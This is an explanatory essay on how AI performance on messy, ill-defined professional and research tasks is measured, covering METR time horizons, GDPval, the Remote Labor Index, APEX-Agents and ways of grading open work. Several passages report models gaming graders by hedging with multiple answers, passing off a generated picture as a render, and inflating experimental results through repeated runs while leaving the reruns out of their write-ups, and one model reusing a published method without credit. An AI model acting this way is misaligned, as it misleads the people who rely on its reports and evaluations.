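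Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. These tasks are well defined because METR designed them to be self-contained, with clear criteria that a program can check.

### Sixteen kinds of mess

Kwa and colleagues suspected that models did worse when tasks lacked clear feedback or required them to seek out information. To test this, they gave every task longer than about a minute one point for each of 16 "messiness factors". The factors fall roughly into three groups:

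| What the factors concern | Factors |
|---|---|
| How well the task is defined | Scoring not fully explained; unstated requirements that a useful result must meet; no means of checking the answer along the way; scoring not fully automatic; information to seek out |
| How forgiving the setting is | A limited resource; a state that is hard to reset; irreversible mistakes; a changing environment; effects that are hard to trace to one's own actions; opponents who exploit errors; real-time coordination |
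| What sort of task it is | A real-life source; a novel situation; a need to modify oneself or one's tools; a need to improve one's own general performance |

A task can be messy in this sense without being ill-defined. Chess against a strong opponent would earn a point because the opponent punishes errors, yet its rules and result are clear. The total score therefore combines how well defined a task is with other sources of difficulty.

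Among tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower for the models. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in success that length didn't explain. But the tasks averaged only 3.2 points, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. If the linear trend continued that far, the success rate would be 47 to 96 percentage points lower than on an average task, which for many models would put it below zero. The trend therefore can't be linear over the whole range, and nobody has measured where it stops being linear.

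The link may also be exaggerated, because Kwa and colleagues chose factors they expected to trouble the models of the time. They also tried making a single task messier, and OpenAI's o1 unexpectedly did better. The original task was to answer a question about a certain result in the "AR report". In the messier version, they scrambled the file names and didn't specify the report. People took 53 minutes, up from 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The report was actually called the "ARA report", and in the original version o1 had often searched for "AR report", found nothing and guessed. With less information, it searched more widely. One task is weak evidence, but it shows that giving a misleading detail can hurt performance more than leaving the detail out.

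A small test on METR's own software gives a better idea of how much context matters. Contractors who were new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as its maintainers did. One job, adding comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half. Models failed it in all 30 attempts. They knew the tools better than the contractors did but struggled with the wider context of the project. How long a task takes, and whether it gets done at all, can therefore depend on background knowledge that the written request leaves out.

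### Which result should be the headline

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR publicised the wrong figure. No model exceeded 30% on the messier half of the tasks, which he considers more realistic, and he sees a strong case for making this the main result. He also objects that METR recruited people mainly through its own professional network and paid them by the hour, which may have lengthened the human times.

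The 30% figure is a good reason not to read a two-hour horizon as the ability to do two hours of a programmer's job. But messier tasks also tend to be longer, so the figure partly reflects length. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the neater group. METR found no sign that progress on the messier tasks had stalled or was much slower than on the neater ones.

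Both readings can be right. Suppose a model's horizon is a quarter as long on messy tasks as on neat ones, and both horizons double every seven months. Models would then reach any given horizon on messy tasks 14 months later than on neat ones. The lower success rate would matter much more to someone buying a system today than to someone forecasting the next decade. The data support this only for tasks with messiness scores of up to eight, and they can't show whether the messiness factors that concern how clearly a task is defined follow the same trend as the others.

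In January 2026, one of the paper's main authors described the method's limits in a note for METR. Horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software. On one set of freelance projects, the price of a job, a rough guide to its length, didn't predict success at all. He also pointed out that developers can train models on anything a program can grade, so a benchmark of such tasks will tend to overestimate performance on real work. He still stood by the long-run rate of doubling, which he considered more important than the horizon of any one model.

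Individual estimates have since become very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the collection. In May 2026, METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks would help, but Lee points out that goals tend to change over weeks or months, and people may disagree about whether the work was done well. Most human projects of that length also involve other people, and METR's collection contains no task in which the agent exchanges messages with a person while working.

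## Benchmarks built from paid professional work

Most of METR's tasks are in software, and a program can check the results. Three newer benchmarks use paid work from other fields, where the product may be a price quotation, a video or a legal opinion. OpenAI created GDPval. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and Scale AI created the Remote Labor Index. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write tests and training data for AI developers, created APEX-Agents. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, compares all three.

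| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 in 44 occupations | 240 in 23 categories of freelance work | 480 in investment banking, consulting and corporate law |
| Source | Experts, drawing on their own past work | Mostly jobs that freelancers had done for clients | Experts, after acting out a client project |
| Files supplied | Only relevant ones | Only relevant ones | Relevant ones among many irrelevant ones |
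| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Usual product | Document, spreadsheet or slides | 3D model, video, audio or design | Short written answer |

The averages hide a wide spread. Half of the freelance projects took 11.5 hours or less, while some took more than 100.

### A quotation, a ring and a data breach

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and picked the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quotation for a prospective client. The model receives the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards online, and produces an Excel file. Experts in the occupation compare this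 file with a professional's version without knowing which is which. The main score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses old jobs from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone (a long oval with pointed ends) instead of an emerald-cut one. The AI agent gets a photograph and a table of specifications, and must deliver a 3D model and realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. Human evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it.

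Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) based the tasks in *APEX-Agents* on role play. Teams of bankers, consultants or lawyers spent five to ten days carrying out an invented project, with one expert playing the customer. Each project's emails, spreadsheets and reports became a "world" of 166 files on average, and experts then wrote tasks that an agent could complete only by using those files. In one task, the agent has to decide whether the data exposed in a breach are personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The files include the facts of the breach and articles about the GDPR, but also papers about an unrelated client and privacy laws from outside the EU. An attempt succeeds only if it meets every criterion in the task's rubric, about four on average.

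### Scores since September 2025

The newest scores below come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*.

| Benchmark | First published best | Best in February 2026 | Newest best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, September 2025) | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) |
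| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (Manus, October 2025) | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash, January 2026) | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 84.2% (Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026, revised tasks) |

The percentages are not comparable across rows. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74% on GDPval because experts preferred its work to a professional's in 60% of comparisons and rated the two equal in 14%. Two equally good professionals who tied as often would each score 57% (14 + 86/2). The score doesn't show how many of the model's files were fit to send, because a poor file can beat a worse one. In APEX-Agents, a useful answer can fail because it omits a single fact.

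Reports also disagree slightly about the best result on the Remote Labor Index. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gave it as 16.1% in early July. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had graded only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to Fable 5, and that the rate would be 14.6% if the model had failed the other 22. Both figures fit 35 successes. The 15.8% now on the developers' page fits 38 successes out of 240, so it probably includes the missing projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official table of results, gives no confidence interval. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, the interval would run from about 12% to 21%. The exact rate is therefore quite uncertain, but it is clearly an improvement on the earlier 2.5%, which was six projects.

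The rise on APEX-Agents is harder to interpret because Mercor changed the benchmark in September 2026. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that the best score on the old version was 49.6% in June. On the revised version, Claude Fable 5.1 began at 68.6%. Clearer tasks and better models both contributed to that jump, but the published scores don't show how much each did. The later rise to 84.2% was on the revised tasks.

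GDPval scores have kept rising, but the public tasks may now overstate the models' ability. Mercor added 132 tasks of its own and scored the models itself. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 88.3% on the public tasks and 75.8% on the extended benchmark. The new tasks may be harder, or developers may have trained on the public ones or very similar ones. Newer models also don't always do better. On another adaptation of GDPval, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which means the newer model would be expected to win about 44% of direct comparisons. It also took about half as many turns per task, so it may have done less work on each one.

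### Longer jobs were not harder

In February 2026, benchmarks with longer tasks were not consistently harder for models. Models did best on GDPval's seven-hour tasks and much worse on the two-hour tasks in APEX-Agents. Differences in scoring and subject could explain that. More surprisingly, when the Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index's projects by how long they had taken the freelancers, each model's success rate was flat or rose slightly from shorter to longer projects.

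METR's time horizon is based on the opposite assumption, that success falls as jobs get longer. With the slope in the earlier example, a job ten times as long would have about a seventh of the odds of success, so a model that completed 30% of five-hour projects would complete only about 6% of fifty-hour ones. The Remote Labor Index has too few successes to rule out a gentle decline, and errors in freelancers' self-reported hours could hide part of one, but a fall from 30% to 6% would be hard to miss.

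The developers' explanation is that people and models find different things laborious. A musician may transcribe a piece fairly quickly, but current models can't do it reliably. An illustrator or programmer may need hours for something that a model finishes in minutes. Brand and Burnham examined the ten public projects and concluded that the long ones mostly involve many fiddly details. One freelancer reported spending 60 hours on a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Those hours measure how much handwork the job needed with a freelancer's tools, which may have little to do with how many difficult decisions it required.

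Length can still matter within one trade. Suppose a model succeeds at 5% of short transcription jobs and 2% of long ones, and at 45% of short web graphics jobs and 30% of long ones. If web graphics make up a fifth of the short jobs and two-fifths of the long ones, the overall success rate is 13% for both lengths:

short jobs: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 45% = 13%

long jobs: 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 30% ≈ 13%

The flat result is therefore compatible with METR's finding about software, but it is good evidence against using human hours as a common scale of difficulty for music, architecture and programming. A buyer who learns that a model can handle "ten-hour tasks" also needs to know which trade those tasks come from.

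### What the benchmarks leave open

Brand and Burnham argue that the tasks in all three benchmarks are well defined and relatively self-contained. The agent receives one prompt, works alone and hands in one result. People doing similar work often go back and forth with a client to learn what the client wants, agree on requirements and get feedback. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply only the files the agent needs. APEX-Agents includes the clutter of a real office, but its instructions are still self-contained. None of the tasks requires the agent to consider the policies, habits and strategy of a wider business.

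They conclude that even near-perfect scores would not show that AI could take over whole professions. They expect professions to change as programming already has, with people doing less of the work by hand and more planning, delegating and checking. The developers mostly agree about these limits. Patwardhan and colleagues exclude work that depends on communication between people, and OpenAI describes GDPval as "well-specified knowledge work" in its announcement of GPT-5.5.

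Going through the four parts of a problem gives a more mixed picture.

| Part | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Relevant files supplied, other facts often online | Relevant files supplied | Relevant files supplied, but the agent must find them |
| Goal | Stated, with some freedom of style | Stated, with much left to taste | Stated, including the form of the answer |
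| Permitted steps | Agent's choice, but no questions to the client | Agent's choice, but no questions to the client | Agent's choice, but no questions and no web search |
| Test of success | An expert's preference | Whether a reasonable client would accept the work | A list of required facts |

Only APEX-Agents comes close to having an answer key. In the example Vidgen and colleagues give, the agent must report a company's price-earnings ratio to two decimal places, and the prompt specifies which share price and earnings figure to use. This is an exercise, like finding the present value of three payments, except that the agent must also find the numbers.

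The freelance briefs leave more open than "well defined" suggests. One is for an animated advertisement of about 60 seconds for a tree-care company, in a flat design, that explains how the company works and builds trust in the brand. The only file provided is a recording of the voice-over. "Build trust" is an open constraint, much like Reitman's "fugue", and the animator has to decide what would satisfy it. Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics for each project, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. Many of these projects are not well defined by McCarthy's definition, because no machine could test the result. Brand and Burnham are right about the narrower point that the client's side of the problem is complete when the agent starts.

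A brief in the benchmark may be more complete than the one the freelancer originally received. The professionals who had finished the jobs supplied the briefs and files, and the developers went back to them when something was unclear or missing. If a client forgot to mention the length of a video and the freelancer had to ask, the benchmark's brief may now include the answer. The developers also left out projects that required interaction with the client. These steps were sensible for making a fair test, but they removed the situations in which a freelancer discovers that a brief is incomplete.

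### Hedged answers and unread emails

Mercor's revision of APEX-Agents shows how improving a test can make its problems better defined. In early July 2026, the company found that some models were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one correct answer. The grader checked whether the right fact appeared, so extra guesses helped. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) call this "scattergunning" in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*. Mercor cut the benchmark to 80 tasks in each field, had experts check that every task had one correct answer, told models not to hedge, and changed the grader to give no credit for a hedged item.

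Bennett and colleagues concede that several answers are arguably right when a fact really is missing. An adviser who can't reach the client about the three payments should probably give the gain or loss at several rates and explain what the choice depends on. This answer would fail on the revised benchmark, because the client's rate is always somewhere in the files. That makes the penalty fair, but it also means the score can't show whether an agent recognises when the files lack a fact it needs.

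Agents still have to search for some of the facts. Where the original tasks were not specific enough, Mercor added the missing details, such as the conventions a firm follows in its analyses, to emails, spreadsheets and other documents. The models were told that these might contain useful context. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the communications in 93.1% of its runs, but Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%. When Kimi K3 searched, its success on the same tasks was 29.7% higher on Mercor's measure. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because the models chose when to search, but comparing runs on the same task rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, that Kimi K3 searched mainly on easy tasks.

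GPT-5.6 Sol had shown a similar weakness in Huang and colleagues' experiment, where it led only when the instructions were complete. The missing details were available in one test but often not in the other. Together, the results suggest that strong models can lack the habit of looking for unstated requirements, and that developers could probably train them to do it.

Models are also inconsistent, which is a problem for anyone who wants to delegate this kind of work. In the original study, GPT-5.2 solved 40.0% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts but only 11.0% in all eight. GPT-6 Astra, the most consistent model on the revised version, solved 56.3% of tasks in all four runs. Bennett and colleagues saw some models find the right email in one run and not look for it in the next.

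### Tools, real briefs and the rest of the job

The very low early scores on the Remote Labor Index are poor evidence that AI can't handle ill-defined problems. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults evaluators noted in about 400 reviews. They found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies in 14.8%. One agent supplied an eight-second video to a client who wanted eight minutes. In another project, a house looked different from one picture to the next. These are mostly failures to carry out a brief the agent had been given, and many arose because the agent couldn't look at or listen to its own work.

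Weak tools account for some of the failures. According to Brand and Burnham, the first runs had a one-hour limit and little relevant software. Agents worked on Linux, where Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run, so they had to use substitutes. On GDPval, simple changes to the prompt helped. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares until Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check its files as images, among other instructions. The squares disappeared, and the share of comparisons GPT-5 won rose by about 5 percentage points with the new prompt.

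But better tools alone weren't enough for older models to score well. The Remote Labor Index had already extended the time limit and installed more software when it tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only about 4%. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their drafts. With these, GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Fable 5 reached 15.8%. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the others, because it costs more to run. The developers set the budgets so that few projects would hit the limit, so money is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The rise since 2025 must therefore reflect both better models and better working conditions, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

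A great deal of paid work arrives with a clear request, which is a good reply to the complaint that complete briefs are unrealistic. Scale AI says it chose freelance projects because they are self-contained, with a brief, a price and a product. Brand and Burnham accept that a tidy set of files is more realistic for a freelancer than for an employee. Someone who buys logos or simple web graphics from strangers can apply the benchmark results almost directly, without having to judge whether the model could run a design studio. For that buyer, a rate that rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months matters more than the missing conversation.

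The reply is weaker for salaried professionals. Before writing their tasks, Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, financial analysts, consultants and lawyers, who said they spent 47% of their time on core activities and another 28% on communications and meetings. Even the core work included talking to customers, which made up about a tenth of it for consultants and lawyers. If an agent produced every spreadsheet and memo perfectly, someone would still have to attend the meetings, where clients often explain what they want the spreadsheet for.

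## How work without an answer key is graded

Nobody can look up whether an animated advertisement builds trust in a tree-care company. Simon's first criterion for a well-structured problem was a definite test that a machine can apply, and much professional work has none. Developers of benchmarks use four substitutes: automatic checks, rubrics, comparison by experts and AI judges. Each replaces the client's question with a narrower one. For the letter advising a client whether to pay 250 for three payments, the narrower questions might be these:

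| Method | What the grader decides | A letter that could get too high a mark |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | Whether the letter contains the figure 7.71 | One with the right figure and reckless advice |
| Rubric | Whether the letter meets each criterion on a list | One that meets them all but is too muddled to act on |
| Comparison by experts | Whether the letter is at least as good as a human adviser's | A poor one set beside a worse one |
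| AI judge | Usually one of the last two, with a model deciding | A persuasive one whose figures the model didn't check |

### Code that passes its tests

The best evidence about automatic checks comes from software, because a project's maintainers already review proposed changes (pull requests) before merging them. Automatic tests check what a program does, but maintainers also care whether other people can read and extend its code.

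In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the human authors' tests in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points). Researchers then reviewed 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The researchers estimated that these four needed 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

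Those reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of software repairs. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests and 47 human changes that the projects had already merged, without being told which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score, and a model with 34% of its work accepted would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, maintainers' acceptance rates averaged 24 points below the test scores (35 points without the adjustment), and they would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

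Maintainers rejected some changes for style, and others because they broke different code or didn't fix the reported problem. The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for one project to 43 for another. Two of the projects had only one reviewer each, so differences between projects may partly reflect how strict individual reviewers were. METR (2026) also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers, though both figures are rough because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

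The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their changes after review, so METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of mergeable work. The study is better evidence about what a test score means than about what an agent could achieve with a maintainer's feedback.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write a pull request's tests to check one particular change, so the tests may fail another valid solution. METR found this in only one of 27 issues it examined, but it had not chosen them at random.

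A check can be so loose that a program passes without attempting the task. In *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (March 2026), Yi Zhou and Basel Shbita describe a program that ignores its instructions and always prints a fixed string, such as "AAA". It scored 17.55 on IFEval, a test of instructions about matters such as length and keywords. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, scored 19.72. The program can score points because a one-word answer stays within a word limit, whatever the question. A score near 20 therefore doesn't show that a model can follow instructions at all, though this doesn't discredit a score of 90.

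### Rubrics and the price of agreement

A rubric lets graders give credit for things that no simple program can detect. How reliably they do so depends on the criteria. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), two bankers separately judged 2,464 criteria for 24 investment-banking tasks and agreed on 92.1% of them.

Some of that agreement would occur by luck. The work met 66.3% of the criteria, so two graders who ticked that share at random would agree on 0.663² + 0.337² = 55.3% of them. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the graders covered:

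(92.1% − 55.3%)/(100% − 55.3%) = 0.82

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.82 is high. But about 60% of the criteria mainly required graders to recompute a figure, match it to a source, or check that a component or label was present. Only 5.2% were mainly about disclosures and whether the written claims matched the analysis.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to grade a much more open task. In mission analysis, a military staff reads a large and partly contradictory set of documents and states the problem before anyone proposes a plan, which is what Schön called problem setting. One criterion is whether a brief brings out the tension between protecting civilians now and preparing for a possible change of regime. Four qualified planners each gave 190 pass-or-fail verdicts. Their agreement, measured with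 a version of kappa for several graders, was 0.42, and they split two against two on 26 of the 190.

Breaking a judgment into pass-or-fail items therefore doesn't guarantee agreement. It is less clear that the openness of the task caused the disagreement. Agreement was lowest on items that described mistakes, where a "pass" confusingly meant that the brief had made the mistake. An AI judge also matched the planners' majority about as well on items that required inference as on facts stated in a single document.

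A rubric's author can usually increase agreement between graders. If the criterion about civilians became "mentions both tasks in the same paragraph", graders would hardly ever differ, but a writer could meet it without recognising any tension between the tasks. The new criterion is reliable because it makes the task better defined, and a high score on it is weaker evidence that the writer can set a problem. Vidgen and colleagues went far in this direction with APEX-Agents, which has about four essential facts per task. Their AI judge matched human verdicts on 98.5% of 747 criteria. But if errors are independent, it would mark all four criteria correctly on only about 94% of tasks (0.985⁴).

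For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues relied on evaluators' overall judgment instead of rubrics. This keeps more of the original task, but when evaluators reject a piece of work, readers can't tell which of many possible faults mattered most.

Zhou and Shbita recommend having a program check whatever it can settle, such as whether a diagram's code is valid, and having judges assess narrow aspects of the rest. They also advise against combining the scores. When they added worked examples to the instructions for drawing diagrams, one small Llama model's logic score rose from 67.71 to 80.58, but its combined score fell. A developer who saw only the combined score might have discarded a change that improved the logic. Separate scores show this trade-off, but someone still has to decide whether better logic is worth the loss elsewhere, and users may reasonably disagree.

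Agreement between graders, however high, doesn't show that a rubric lists the right things. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet shown that a higher score means a better brief. Testing this would require experts to read whole briefs alongside the source documents and rate the briefs freely.

### How often experts agree

GDPval's blind comparisons took experts over an hour each on average. Patwardhan and colleagues report 70.8% agreement between experts, and 65.7% between experts and an automated grader based on GPT-5. They scored a preference for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human as 0, and defined agreement as

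1 − |first score − second score|.

This measure is generous because it gives half credit when only one of the two verdicts is a tie. If 14% of the experts' verdicts were ties, a grader that always declared a tie would score 0.14 × 1 + 0.86 × 0.5 = 57%. Both reported figures are better than that, but less impressive than they first appear.

Patwardhan and colleagues also had other experts rate the work from tasks GPT-5 had lost, and 23% of these second ratings favored the model's version. A single lost comparison is therefore weak evidence that the work was worse. An average over hundreds of comparisons is much more stable, provided the experts' errors don't all favor the same side.

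Evaluators of the Remote Labor Index agreed far more often, on 94.4% of decisions to accept or reject. High agreement was nearly unavoidable, however, because even the best agent at the time completed only 2.5% of projects. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of the work would agree 94.2% of the time. When evaluators compared two AI agents' attempts, with ties allowed, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. They chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time, so most disagreements were over whether a difference was large enough to count.

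Free judgment can also depend on who the grader thinks did the work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed code reviewers on how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, changes that had passed automatic checks. For changes that reorganise code but preserve its behaviour, 146 reviewers rated AI-written code lower than human-written code, and 21 rated it higher. The changes were hypothetical, so the ratings show what reviewers expect, and that expectation may be justified. The result is still a good reason to hide the author's identity from graders, as METR and OpenAI tried to do, although graders can sometimes recognise a model by its distinctive style.

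### AI judges and the attractive bathroom

Expert time is expensive, so developers would like models to do the grading. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index that opens both the agent's work and the freelancer's and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. The developers set its threshold using four older models, so that it accepted about 3% of their work, close to the 3.3% that people had accepted. They then tried it on two newer models:

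| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

GPT-5.5's percentages correspond to people accepting 15 of the 240 projects and the judge accepting 43, so people had rejected at least 28 of the projects the judge accepted. The judge had matched people's overall acceptance rate on older models, but that did not show it could recognise acceptable work. A threshold that keeps out crude failures may let through many polished ones. The developers could reset the threshold for the new models, but only after people had graded enough of the new work to show where it should be.

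The judge's ranking of the models still closely matched the human results, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Similarly, in *MA-Bench*, two alternative AI judges were more lenient than the main one, but any two of the three ranked the models in nearly the same order. A developer choosing between two versions of a model may need only the order, but a firm deciding whether to send work out unchecked needs the actual rate.

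For one of the freelance projects, the client supplied an old floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a new plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Such pictures are normally renders, which software calculates from a 3D model of the room. GPT-5.5 instead made a handsome picture with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. Someone who looked only at the picture could easily approve a bathroom that did not match the 3D model. To discover the substitution, an AI judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes, but operating professional software is among the things current agents do worst, whether they are doing the project or grading it.

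Office files present the same difficulty in a milder form. A spreadsheet cell that displays 257.71 may contain a formula or a typed number, and only the formula will update if the client's interest rate changes. Dücker and colleagues compared AI graders that differ in how closely they inspect such files. One that read only the record of the agent's actions did nearly as well as the best grader on personal-productivity tasks, but fell behind on the banking files. Their own grader, which opens the files in the software the agent used, was the most accurate on both. When it ran on a cheap model, though, its lead over the strongest rival on the banking tasks was negligible.

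GDPval's automated grader had other limitations. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of 220 tasks because the grader could not score them reliably, for example when grading required internet access. The grader also agreed less with experts about work by strong OpenAI models. It runs on an OpenAI model, so it may be biased towards OpenAI models' work. But experts also agree less with one another about strong models, whose work is harder to tell from a professional's. *MA-Bench* measured this kind of bias directly and found that it changed scores by less than 0.03 on a scale where a perfect brief earns 1.

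### What disagreement does to the highest possible score

If graders disagree, flawless work may not earn 100%. The maintainers in METR's study accepted 68% of changes that their own projects had already merged, so a model that wrote equally good code could expect about the same rate. METR adjusts for this, but the 68% comes from only 47 changes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 55% to 81%. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would have an adjusted score of 62% at the low end of that range and 42% at the high end. A model could also exceed 68%, since more reviewers might accept code that was clearer than the original.

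Expert error similarly limits scores based on comparisons. Suppose one of two pieces of work is always better, and each expert independently picks it 82% of the time. Two experts then agree on 0.82² + 0.18² = 70% of comparisons, close to the rate of agreement in GDPval. A model whose work was better every time would still win only 82% of comparisons. The limit rises when one piece is obviously better, because experts then make fewer mistakes. GPT-5.5's reported score on GDPval, 84.9% including ties, is already above 82%.

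In the same example, a perfect judge would agree with each expert 82% of the time, which is more often than the experts agree with each other. An AI judge that comes within five points of the experts' agreement with each other may therefore be more than five points below the best possible judge, although such figures are commonly read as if agreement between experts were the maximum.

All this assumes that one piece of work is better and that disagreement is error. Experts may instead want different things, as the drivers and residents did in the dispute over the bypass. The Remote Labor Index settles disagreements by a majority vote of three evaluators, which gives a stable score but treats the dissenting evaluator's taste as an error. A freelancer has to satisfy only one client, who may share the dissenter's taste.

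## Open-ended research as a test

Researchers must decide for themselves most of what an exercise supplies. They choose a question, decide how to investigate it and judge when the evidence is strong enough to publish. Any of these choices can go wrong even if the rest of the work is flawless. A laboratory can run a careful trial of a drug that no doctor would prescribe, or ask an important question and recruit too few patients to answer it. The AI proofs of autumn 2026 tested little of this judgment, because mathematicians had already stated the conjectures and a program could check many of the proofs.

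Three studies from July to October 2026 gave AI models more of these choices, all in research on AI. Models did badly in two, and the best model beat human experts in the third.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent something as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique human researchers had recently published. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, 3,000 GPU-hours each (GPUs are chips developers use to train models). Each model had to develop a new technique that beat a strong existing one. It had no internet access and had to think of ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

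On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training considerably. At similar training times, it achieved only 15%. Sol also seems to have copied existing methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so a useless method will sometimes look good. If its scores vary around the baseline with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above it. The transcripts show that both models recognised this and repeated the runs anyway. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A researcher who delegated such a project would have to check every result.

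A lack of ideas only partly explains the poor results. Epoch AI also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. Neither model matched the published result, and Fable 5 didn't match it either, even when it had the paper's text.

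The standard was also very high, because Epoch AI compared the models with a successful paper that it had picked after publication. Many human projects never produce such a paper, so the study doesn't show how often a human team with the same 3,000 GPU-hours would have succeeded.

### Two unpublished questions

Epoch AI's models had a score to raise. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed even that in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the "personas" of language models and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a model built for tables have changed in character.

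Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, paid GPU time and access to the open web. They had to write papers good enough for the conference, and the original authors then graded these papers as reviewers would. The personas paper scored 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the tables paper scored 1 ("strong reject").

The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable drafts. The authors also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

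But the agents gave up on those ideas after small tests, often with hand-picked or artificial data. The personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found nothing useful and argued that no such signal existed. One of the people who wrote the question called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

An AI reviewer rejected the agents' drafts in every round and raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. In Simon's account of design, noticing a fault changes the problem the solver works on. After reading about the faults, these agents mostly kept the same problem, adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

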